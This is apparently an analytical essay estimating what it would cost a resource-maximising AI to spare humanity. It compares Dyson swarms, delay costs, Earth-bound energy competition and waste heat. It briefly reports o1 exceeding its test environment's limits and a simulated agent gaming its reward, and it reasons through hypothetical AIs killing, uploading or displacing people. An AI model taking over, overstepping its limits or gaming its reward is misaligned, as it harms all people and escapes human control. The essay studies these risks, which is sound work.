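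Thorstad says he has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise note that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people abroad. These examples are reasons to doubt that real AIs would be indifferent to humans. We can't infer from them what an indifferent AI would do, because it would have no such scruples.

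Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He proves that, on some definitions of power, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. But many pairs of options can't be ranked without knowing something about the goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. Another lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%.

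Tarsney thinks this matters less for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents that maximise anything would be tempted by such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for so much power. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza toppings anyone else suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. Energy is harder to share, because energy spent computing digits of pi can't also heat a house.

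### Systems that only partly pursue a goal

All of these results assume an agent that consistently maximises something. Katja Grace (2022), of the research project AI Impacts, asks in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* whether developers will build many such agents. She describes a range from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence your culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She places what she calls weak pseudo-agents between these extremes. They make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North".

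Grace expects buyers to want some of the abilities of systems at the far end, but not all of them. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Buyers also have a reason to avoid systems near the far end if those systems tend to do damage. She also points out that an agent with short-term goals has little use for vast resources. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring the means to become a better player.

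In the thread that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems pushes AIs the other way. He describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. The model got into the system running the test and started a new copy of the program, with a command to print the text. Yudkowsky thinks that rewarding a model for solving difficult problems produces this kind of persistence by default. The model did find a route that its testers hadn't planned, but it used its access to finish its assigned task, so this is weak evidence that it would gather resources without limit.

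### Goals that an AI can satisfy

Other goals seem to need only a fixed amount of resources, but could still give an AI a reason to keep using more. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again in case it had made a mistake, then build better instruments and check once more. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the AI had no other goals and checking had no downside, it would never have a reason to stop.

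This AI still maximises the probability that it has made 32 paperclips. A *satisficer* stops once a result is good enough. One that accepted 99.9% certainty would count the paperclips once or twice and finish. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The account matters here because, if anything that makes success slightly more likely promotes the goal, even the goal of making 32 paperclips could justify taking a planet.

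Even Bostrom's AI might leave humans alone if taking their resources were risky. Once it was 99.9999% sure it had made enough paperclips, further checks could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. Using humans' resources for those checks would not be worth a conflict with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the paperclips. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept the same risk if it could gain enough of them. But Bostrom's AI would lose this reason to leave humans alone if it became so powerful that they posed no risk to the paperclips.

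Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to rely on satisficers. They may not remain satisficers. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the work, since that would be a good enough way to reach its goal, just as a very lazy person might find it easiest to create a servant who isn't lazy. He also expects training to produce complicated goals with many parts, and an AI would have a reason to seek more energy if spending it could always advance even one of those parts slightly.

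Yudkowsky's simpler reason is that developers would keep building. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody. OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. He concludes that stopping them would take an international treaty, because companies will keep looking for more profitable systems.

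The number of developers does make a difference. If 20 developers each built a superintelligence, and each had a 90% chance of getting one that was easily satisfied, the chance that all 20 were would be only about 12%. This assumes that the results are independent and that nobody, human or AI, could restrain the exceptions. Companies earn money from AIs that do what customers want, and an AI that took the customers' resources for itself would be a poor product, so the most profitable AI isn't necessarily one that wants unlimited resources. Grace argues that the market may favour more persistent AIs up to the point where the damage to users outweighs the benefit. She thinks that point is probably still further than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people.

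### Goals that penalise energy use

An AI whose goal directly penalised energy use or emissions could have a reason to remove humans for being inefficient. It might not want their energy at all. It would object to their using it, which makes its goal different from an indifferent optimiser's, because living humans always use some energy. If the goal deducts *k* points for each unit of energy humans use, and they use *E* units, removing them pays when

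*g* + *kE* > *c* + *p*

Suppose the AI has no use for the energy, so *g* is zero, and it loses 5 points for each of the 1,000 units that humans use. Removing humans would prevent a loss of 5,000 points. If the AI would lose 2,000 points by carrying out the removal and 1,000 by giving up their help, it would gain 2,000 points overall. If humans halved their energy use, removal would prevent a loss of only 2,500 points, so the AI would leave them alone. In this case, efficiency protects humans whatever they use the energy for. But if the loss from carrying out the removal later fell from 2,000 points to 1,000, humans would have to become even more efficient to stay safe.

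Penalising waste is safer than penalising use. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, so better machines could at most cut the average person's use from 2.4 kilowatts to about 0.8 without anyone doing less. An AI that penalised only waste could stop there, but one that penalised all energy use would still have a reason to reduce people's activity or their number. It would also penalise the energy its own machines used, so it might have a reason to shut itself down once it had finished.

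Adding a condition may not fix the goal. If the goal is to "use as little energy as possible while keeping every household warm", the condition is also met when there are no households. Requiring today's population to stay alive and warm would rule that out, but whoever writes the condition would still have to think of everything else people need.

Thorstad quotes a similar example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. Thorstad thinks this is much less likely with systems that learn from human language than with systems that pursue a simple formula. He put the scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it replied that it would not consider infecting people because its goal would be to save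 lives. This answer shows that GPT-4o understood what a person giving that instruction would want, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had been trained only to optimise a number.

Even rewarding an AI on a badly chosen measure might not lead to violence. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. An AI rewarded for low electricity readings might likewise tamper with the meters, which would usually be far easier than removing the people who use the electricity.

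## What it would cost to leave Earth habitable while using the Sun

An optimiser would give up far more energy, matter and time by leaving the whole Earth as it is than by keeping people alive in shelters. The estimates in this section assume an optimiser that can already work anywhere in the solar system and whose goal is to capture as much of the Sun's output as possible.

### How to enclose the Sun

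The usual proposal is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch most of its light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a simple version in which collectors close to a star turn its light into usable energy and send it elsewhere, for instance by laser.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build a swarm of solar collectors from the planet Mercury. The collectors would be at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, 58 million kilometres, where a sphere around the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be much thinner, with struts to hold them in shape.

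The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines would use the power to dig up rock and throw it into space, where factories would turn it into collectors. The new collectors would beam energy back to Mercury, so the machines could dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight falling on the collectors arrives as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that processing the material and placing the collectors takes five years.

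Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. On these assumptions, in five years one square kilometre of collectors could lift enough material to make about 670 more. Six such rounds of growth would cover the whole sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, moving most of its mass in the last four years. People on Earth would therefore see little change in sunlight for decades, then lose nearly all of it within a few years.

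The schedule assumes that machines can do all of this without human help, which nobody has come close to showing. Armstrong and Sandberg mention practical problems, such as cooling Mercury's hot core and keeping the collectors out of each other's way, but argue that the details matter little as long as each batch of collectors helps to make a larger one. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) reaches a similar scale by a different route, with a factory that would have to double about 50 times to produce 3 × 10²⁴ watts, a little under 1% of the Sun's output. That would take 50 years if it doubled every year and 500 if it doubled every decade.

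*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favours Mars over Mercury as the place to manufacture the swarm, because Mars has better surface conditions and is easier to reach. But sunlight is weaker at Mars's distance, so collectors there would have to be larger than at Mercury's. The paper gives a factor of 23, though the planets' average distances from the Sun imply about 15. The choice of distance matters to people on Earth because only a swarm at Mercury's distance would stand between Earth and the Sun.

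### A gap for the Earth's sunlight

The hole that Yudkowsky describes would let through 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. But collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun in 88 days and the Earth takes 365, so a hole between collectors would soon stop pointing at the Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* says that a gap could follow the Earth, but that the difference in orbits would make it hard to arrange.

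The optimiser might instead keep a band clear around the Sun, in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, a band just wide enough for the Earth covers *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is nearly 100,000 times the area of the hole. But collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't stay out of the band, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit or lies in it. They would have to turn edge-on as they passed through, or hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting.

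Both figures treat the Sun as a point of light, when it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. The correction that follows is this text's own calculation, not a published figure. The light that reaches the Earth starts from the whole face of the Sun and narrows on the way, like a cone. If *S* is the Sun's radius, the radius of the cone at a distance *r* from the Sun is

*h* = *S*(1 − *r*/*d*) + *R*(*r*/*d*)

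At Mercury's distance this comes to about 429,000 kilometres, or 67 times the Earth's radius. A hole with that radius covers *h*²/4*r*² of the sphere, or about 0.0014%. A permanently clear band as wide as the hole covers *h*/*r*, or 0.74%.

| Gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Share of the Sun's output let through | Sunlight the Earth receives |
|---|---|---|
| Hole sized to the Earth's share of sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1/30,000 of normal |
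| Band just wide enough for the Earth | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Under 1% of normal |
| Hole wide enough for the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Normal |
| Band wide enough for the whole Sun | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | Normal |

Through the smallest hole, someone on Earth would see only a tiny patch of the Sun, so the planet would freeze.

Nearly all the light that passes through a larger gap misses the Earth. If the optimiser catches that light with more collectors farther out, its loss falls back towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. If it doesn't, it loses everything the gap lets through. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's fortune, the $77 would then become $2.3 million for the hole, or $1.3 billion for the permanent band.

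Turning the collectors edge-on as they passed between the Earth and the Sun would make a permanent band unnecessary. A collector in the plane of the Earth's orbit would make this pass once every 116 days and would have to stay edge-on for about six and a half hours each time. Averaged over the whole swarm, the fraction of light lost would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for the wide hole, before subtracting any light caught farther out.

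### Waste heat and upkeep

Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the swarm would also give off heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a swarm must radiate away all the energy it uses, unless it sends some out of the system in another form, such as radio waves. Most of this waste heat would leave as infrared light.

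If the swarm gave off its heat evenly in all directions, the infrared reaching the Earth would carry as much power as sunlight does now. The Earth would also receive sunlight through the gap. A planet's temperature in kelvins is proportional to the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so doubling that power would warm the Earth by about 50 °C, before extra water vapour in the air trapped more heat. This is why *If Anyone Builds It* warns that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

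Solar panels make the problem harder, because they have to stay cool to work well. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that life on Earth could survive a complete sphere of panels only if the sphere lay beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the sphere would warm the planet. He also describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, made from 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. It would warm the Earth by less than 3 °C but capture only 4% of the Sun's power. An optimiser choosing between this design and a complete swarm would have to give up most of the Sun's power to spare the Earth, not just a billionth of it.

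The optimiser would probably have options beyond those two. Seen from the Sun, the Earth takes up less than a billionth of the sky, so the swarm could send its heat in almost any other direction. It might do this with reflective screens on the Earth-facing side of each radiator. *If Anyone Builds It* says that preserving the Earth is probably possible but would take effort, though it doesn't give a figure for how much.

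Even after the swarm was complete, the optimiser would also have to keep the gap clear for as long as it wanted people to live on Earth. A few broken collectors would do little harm. If 1% of them stuck facing the Sun, the Earth would lose about 1% of its sunlight and cool by around 0.6 °C, ignoring feedbacks such as growing ice sheets. But if the optimiser stopped repairing and steering the collectors altogether, the gap would gradually fill.

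An optimiser might also take the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years, because the Sun holds nearly everything useful within four light years. Once the Sun stopped shining, a gap in a swarm would no longer light the Earth, but the AI could light it artificially. Perfectly efficient lamps would need the energy from fusing about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second, while the Sun now fuses about 600 million tonnes a second. This is the same 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of today's output, but the AI would also have to build the lamps and stop the Earth drifting outwards as the Sun's gravity weakened.

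### Turchin's count of atoms

Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks, took up Yudkowsky's remark about atoms and worked out how much an AI would gain from the atoms in human bodies. He multiplied 7.5 billion people by 70 kilograms to get 5.25 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and divided that by the mass of the planets, about 2.6 × 10²⁷ kilograms. Human bodies come to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the total. (His one-line summary prints the decimal with a zero too many.)

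Turchin also estimated the mass of a space habitat. He allowed 1,000 kilograms of equipment for each kilogram of human, or 70 tonnes a person, which raises the share to 2 × 10⁻¹³. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and normally houses seven people. That is 60 tonnes each, close to Turchin's figure, though the station depends on food deliveries from Earth. If an AI needed 30 years to turn all the planets into spaceships, and the time was proportional to the mass, setting aside the habitat's mass would change its schedule by about 0.2 milliseconds.

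The estimate assumes that the AI has very advanced nanotechnology, that it wants only atoms, and that each extra kilogram is worth as much to it as the last. Turchin also limits the AI to the solar system, reasoning that human atoms would lose most of their value to it once it reached other stars.

Under these assumptions, the habitat would take up very little of the AI's resources, but by the same method, sparing the Earth would take up far more. The Earth has about 0.2% of the planets' total mass and is ten billion times as massive as the habitat. If the AI could mine the Sun too, the Earth's share of the available matter would fall to about three parts in a million, which is still thousands of times the share of sunlight the Earth receives. An AI that wanted matter and never left the solar system would therefore lose a much larger share of what it wanted by sparing the Earth than one that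 wanted only light.

A reader of Turchin's estimate objected that it should measure how much each way of sparing humans would slow the AI down, rather than count atoms. An AI that left the Earth alone would have to get its first materials elsewhere, and one that moved everybody into a habitat would have to build the habitat first. Neither delay depends much on how much people weigh. Turchin agreed that this needed working out. He guessed that leaving the Earth untouched would delay an AI by about a year, give or take a factor of ten, and deprive it of about a billionth of everything it could have.

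### What a delay costs

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. He adds that on views like Yudkowsky's, which he finds implausible, the delay would be more like hours or days. This delay is much of the reason he puts the gain from killing humans at only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach.

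Neither of them shows how to get from a month to a billionth, but it is possible to check. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe anything setting out from here could ever reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving now could reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost to a year's delay is

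3 × 1/(16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. The share is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, because slower craft can reach fewer galaxies to begin with.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 0.2 milliseconds | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
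| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5.5 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 million years | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to delays of about two days to five and a half years, which includes a month. Greenblatt's "well under a billionth" also holds for a delay of a month or a year. Both estimates fit the arithmetic, provided the two men are right about the length of the delay, which is a guess in each case.

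Such a delay might come from starting with less equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm has to double in area about 55 times in 31 years, or once every seven months on average. If leaving the Earth alone forced an optimiser to start with half as much equipment, it would finish about seven months later and lose 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable universe. If it had to start with a thousandth as much, it would need ten more doublings, finish nearly six years later and lose slightly more than a billionth of the reachable universe.

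For an optimiser that expands to other galaxies, the gap in the swarm also matters mainly as a delay, because the Sun is only one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if each probe carried a 30-gram self-copying machine, the swarm could launch probes to every galaxy in range with at most six hours of its power. Even the wasteful permanent band would add less than three minutes to those six hours. With 500-tonne machines, the largest they consider, the launch could take 11,400 years. The band would then add 84 years, and the optimiser would lose 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the resources within reach. That optimiser would have more reason to turn its collectors edge-on, which would cut the delay to about two months.

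An optimiser that stayed in the solar system would lose a similar share of its total through delay. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so waiting a year before collecting its light would waste about one part in 5 billion. But the gap would reduce the energy it collected for as long as the swarm lasted. If it let the stray light go, it would lose 0.0014% or 0.74% of the Sun's energy, far more than a billionth.

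These figures also depend on the optimiser being patient. Greenblatt points out that an AI that strongly preferred to have things soon could lose much more from a month's delay. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, the delay would reduce the value of everything it could obtain by about 0.08%, roughly 50 million times the figure in the table. He adds that such an AI would have less reason to take over, since much of the value would be gone by the time it had finished.

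Greenblatt's other exception is a race in which several AIs compete for the same resources and can't agree on a slower pace. If each AI's industry doubled every seven months, and one AI paused for a month to protect humans, its rivals' industry would end up about 10% larger than its own. The pause would waste almost none of the universe's resources, but the AI that paused might lose a large part of its share of them.

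The cosmology could be wrong too. Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies might not move out of reach in this way, and a patient optimiser would have less reason to hurry.

### The Earth, shelters or digital copies

Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing humans by how much of the AI's resources they would use. Preserving the Earth would take the most, followed by keeping people physically alive somewhere else, and then keeping them only as *uploads*, digital copies of their minds made by scanning their brains. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and uploads might take about a trillionth or less.

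| What the optimiser keeps | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the planets' mass | Greenblatt's estimate of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ or more | 2 × 10⁻³ | Probably under 10⁻⁹ |
| Everyone, in shelters | About 8 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | Less than the whole Earth |
| Digital copies of everyone | No estimate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less |

The figure of 8 × 10⁻¹² for shelters is based on the assumption that people keep using as much energy as they do now and grow their food under as much light as today's cropland receives. The mass of the shelters is Turchin's estimate for a space habitat. For the copies, he assumed computers a thousand times lighter than the bodies they replaced. The row for copies is the most speculative because nobody has ever copied a human mind.

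A shelter would save people's lives but very little else. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the rest of life on Earth while it kept people in shelters. Many people would see that as a catastrophe, even though humans would survive.

Many would call the third option death. Suppose an AI scans a woman's brain, starts a digital copy of her mind and then destroys her body. The copy remembers her childhood and may sincerely believe it is her. But if the AI had left her body alone after the scan, she would still be sitting there, and she would probably not agree to be killed just because a copy of her existed. People who think a person is a particular living body will say she died, while those who think memories and character are what matter may say she survived.

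Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person consents to it, or would be fine with it on reflection. Otherwise, he does. By that standard, an AI could upload all 8 billion people and still have killed most of them. Soares is stricter about imitations, and doesn't think an AI has spared humanity if it only builds an improved version of humans to suit itself.

The small amount of resources needed to spare humans is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If keeping humans as uploads takes a trillionth of the available resources and preserving the Earth takes close to a billionth, an AI could save nearly all of the resources needed to preserve the Earth by choosing uploads. It would have no reason to use more unless it cared about people's bodies, their consent or the planet they live on.

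## Competition for resources while the optimiser is confined to Earth

An AI that has only begun to gather resources can't collect the Sun's output, so humans' resource use should be compared with what is available on Earth. The AI would depend on power grids, land, water, ores and factories, and humans hold nearly all of these. Today's data centres use about 55 gigawatts on average, while the world's energy supply is 19 terawatts. If an AI controlled every data centre and nothing else, taking the rest of the world's energy would multiply its supply about 340 times. If it had a complete Dyson swarm, the same energy would add almost nothing.

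Taking resources would also be harder at the start. Humans could cut the power to the AI's buildings, which raises *c*, and the AI would need people to mine ore, repair transformers and make chips, which raises *p*. While it depended on people for this work, it would have little to gain by removing them to free up the resources they use. Competition over resources is therefore probably most dangerous to humans after an AI can run mines and factories without people but before it can easily work beyond the Earth.

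### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity use that year, which was 28,200 terawatt-hours according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres therefore drew an average of 55 gigawatts, about a fourteenth of the power that human bodies run on.

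Electricity use by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025. The IEA at first expected all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* of 19 November 2026 puts the figure at roughly 1,000. That would be an average of 114 gigawatts, or about 3% of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use by then. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase, and that shortages of grid connections, memory chips and power equipment are slowing growth.

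Better efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. But people use AI more often, and for tasks such as making videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. Likewise, an AI could use less energy per task than a human and still use more energy in total than all humans do.

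### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and told regulators not to connect any more until they had finished it. His reasons included affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for local communities. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the most the grid had ever supplied was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July.

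Developers will never build many of these projects. In September the grid's operator, ERCOT, excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts of demand from its first group study of large users. It conditionally gave its top ranking to 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts, which is still a lot for a grid whose record demand is 91 gigawatts.

National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, and that the agency resumed issuing them on 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended, and ERCOT had until 10 December to report on its audit. Developers might be able to avoid the pause by building data centres that generate their own power and stay off the ERCOT grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data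 Center Interconnections* (2026).

Many residents near data centres worry about their electricity bills. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA has found no consistent link between data-centre capacity and higher prices. If a grid has spare power and a data centre pays for its own connection, other customers may benefit because another large user helps pay for the existing power stations and lines. If the grid needs new power stations and lines and all customers share the cost, households can pay more.

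Companies asked for electricity for data centres, a governor stopped them, and officials will decide who gets it. Because people are making these decisions, the dispute does not show an AI displacing humans. If a family in Texas pays more for electricity because of a data centre, it has lost out to a company and that company's customers. The dispute does show that developers can want more power than a large grid can deliver, and that a government can still refuse them. To take resources against human wishes, an AI would have to overcome such refusals or persuade people not to make them.

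### The limit set by waste heat

Even with unlimited fuel, an AI confined to Earth would be limited by heat, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up warming their surroundings. The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so adding one watt of heat to each square metre would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is about 9,200 times what data centres use today (13 doublings), but only 27 times the world's whole energy supply (fewer than five doublings).

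Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much a planet warms as its inhabitants use more energy. For small amounts of heat, their formula comes to

Δ*T* ≈ *T*₀ × *Q* / ((1 − *A*) × *S*)

Here *T*₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvins, and *Q* is the extra heat in watts per square metre. *A* is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3, and *S* is the sunlight reaching the Earth, 1,360 watts per square metre. With these values, one extra watt per square metre warms the Earth by about 0.3 °C.

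The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground or sea, which absorbs more sunlight. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add about 4 watts per square metre of heating and eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat works in much the same way, one watt per square metre would cause about 0.8 °C of warming.

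Balbi and Lingam check their formula against climate simulations of the continental United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre of heating in those regions, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Heat from one region spreads to its neighbours, so this comparison probably understates what heating the whole planet would do.

Waste heat from energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases humans have added to the air. An AI that ran on coal or gas would therefore cause serious warming through its emissions long before its waste heat mattered.

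Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels from earlier research: a rapid rise of about 6 °C, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and a rise of about 42 °C, which could make the Earth lose much of its water. They also cite work suggesting that 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans. By their formula, a 6 °C rise takes about 20 watts of heat per square metre, and a 12 °C rise takes about 42 watts. The table shows how many years data centres would take to reach those levels of heat output at different growth rates, starting from 55 gigawatts.

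| Growth in power use | Years to 1 W/m² | Years to 6 °C | Years to 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% a year, as for all data centres in 2025 | 58 | 77 | 82 |
| 50% a year, as for AI data centres in 2025 | 23 | 30 | 32 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Doubling every seven months | 8 | 10 | 11 |

None of these rows is a forecast, since the IEA expects growth of around 15% a year only until 2030. The last row uses the average pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's solar swarm. The temperatures leave out feedbacks, which would bring the 6 °C level forward by about one and a half doublings. But the formula gives the eventual warming from the heat, and the oceans would delay some of it.

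The rate of growth matters much more than these corrections. If power use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would go from barely noticeable to 6 °C in under five years. Governments would have little time to respond, even if they were still able to.

Chips and power stations work better in cool surroundings, so an AI might cool the Earth by putting reflective particles in the air or shades in space, both of which Balbi and Lingam mention. But the temperature that suited its machines might still be far too high for people or crops.

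### Heat from reactors and heat from solar panels

How soon an AI reached these limits would depend on where its energy came from. Nuclear reactors, fusion plants and coal-fired power stations add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel. Satellites that beamed solar power to Earth would add heat too. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only if they reflect less light than the surface they cover.

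Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect solar panels, which reflect nothing and turn all the light they absorb into power, would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels add more because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. A patch of desert that receives 100 watts of sunlight might reflect 30 of them. A panel there that absorbs all the light would keep those 30 watts on Earth and supply 20 watts of electricity, so it would add 1.5 watts of heat per watt supplied. A nuclear power station adds about three watts per watt supplied, including the heat from using the electricity.

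But solar panels take up space. If the ground receives an average of 200 watts per square metre and panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, supplying 5 × 10¹⁴ watts would take about 13 million square kilometres, or about four-fifths of the area of the world's cropland. An AI could use deserts or the sea first, but if its power use doubled fewer than four more times, its panels would cover an area as large as all the land on Earth. A solar-powered AI could therefore displace people from their farmland before it made Earth too hot for them.

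### Burning the biosphere

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that living things would be useful as fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on the same area for a day, though he says he hasn't checked the calculation for years.

Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in plants. Burning plant matter releases about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon in it, so the whole biosphere holds about 2 × 10²² joules. The Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in about 32 hours.

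Soares's figure is more accurate on land, where nearly all the plant matter is. The living matter on an average square metre of land contains about 134 megajoules of energy, and about 17 megajoules of sunlight reach that square metre each day after clouds and air reflect or absorb the rest. The living matter therefore holds about eight days' worth of sunlight. A rainforest would hold well over ten days' worth and a wheat field well under ten.

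The same 2 × 10²² joules equals about 33 years of the world's energy supply, so it would be a large gain for an AI that had only just taken over, but a complete Dyson swarm would collect that much in about 50 microseconds.

In a slow build-up, the fuel would probably matter less than the land under it. Solar panels on an average square metre of land would generate as much electricity in about two weeks as a power station could get from burning everything growing there. An AI that expected to spend decades on Earth would gain far more from the panels. It would also need factories and chips before it could use so much fuel. At the rate data centres use electricity today, 2 × 10²² joules would last more than 11,000 years.

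A store of fuel could be more useful in a fast build-up, because the AI might be able to add machines faster than it could add solar panels or reactors. If its power use doubled every year, burning the biosphere could supply all the energy it needed to grow from 55 gigawatts to nearly one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. Within about another year, it would need another energy source. Coal, oil and gas would still be easier fuels to start with, since humans have already built the mines, wells and power stations for them.

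In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano accepts that an AI could develop slightly faster by using the biosphere, but he calls the gain a rounding error compared with the time it would lose by keeping the Earth livable. Human bodies would add almost nothing to that gain, since they contain only about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things. If an AI burned the biosphere, most people would starve because it had burned their crops.

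### Oceans as coolant and other industrial damage

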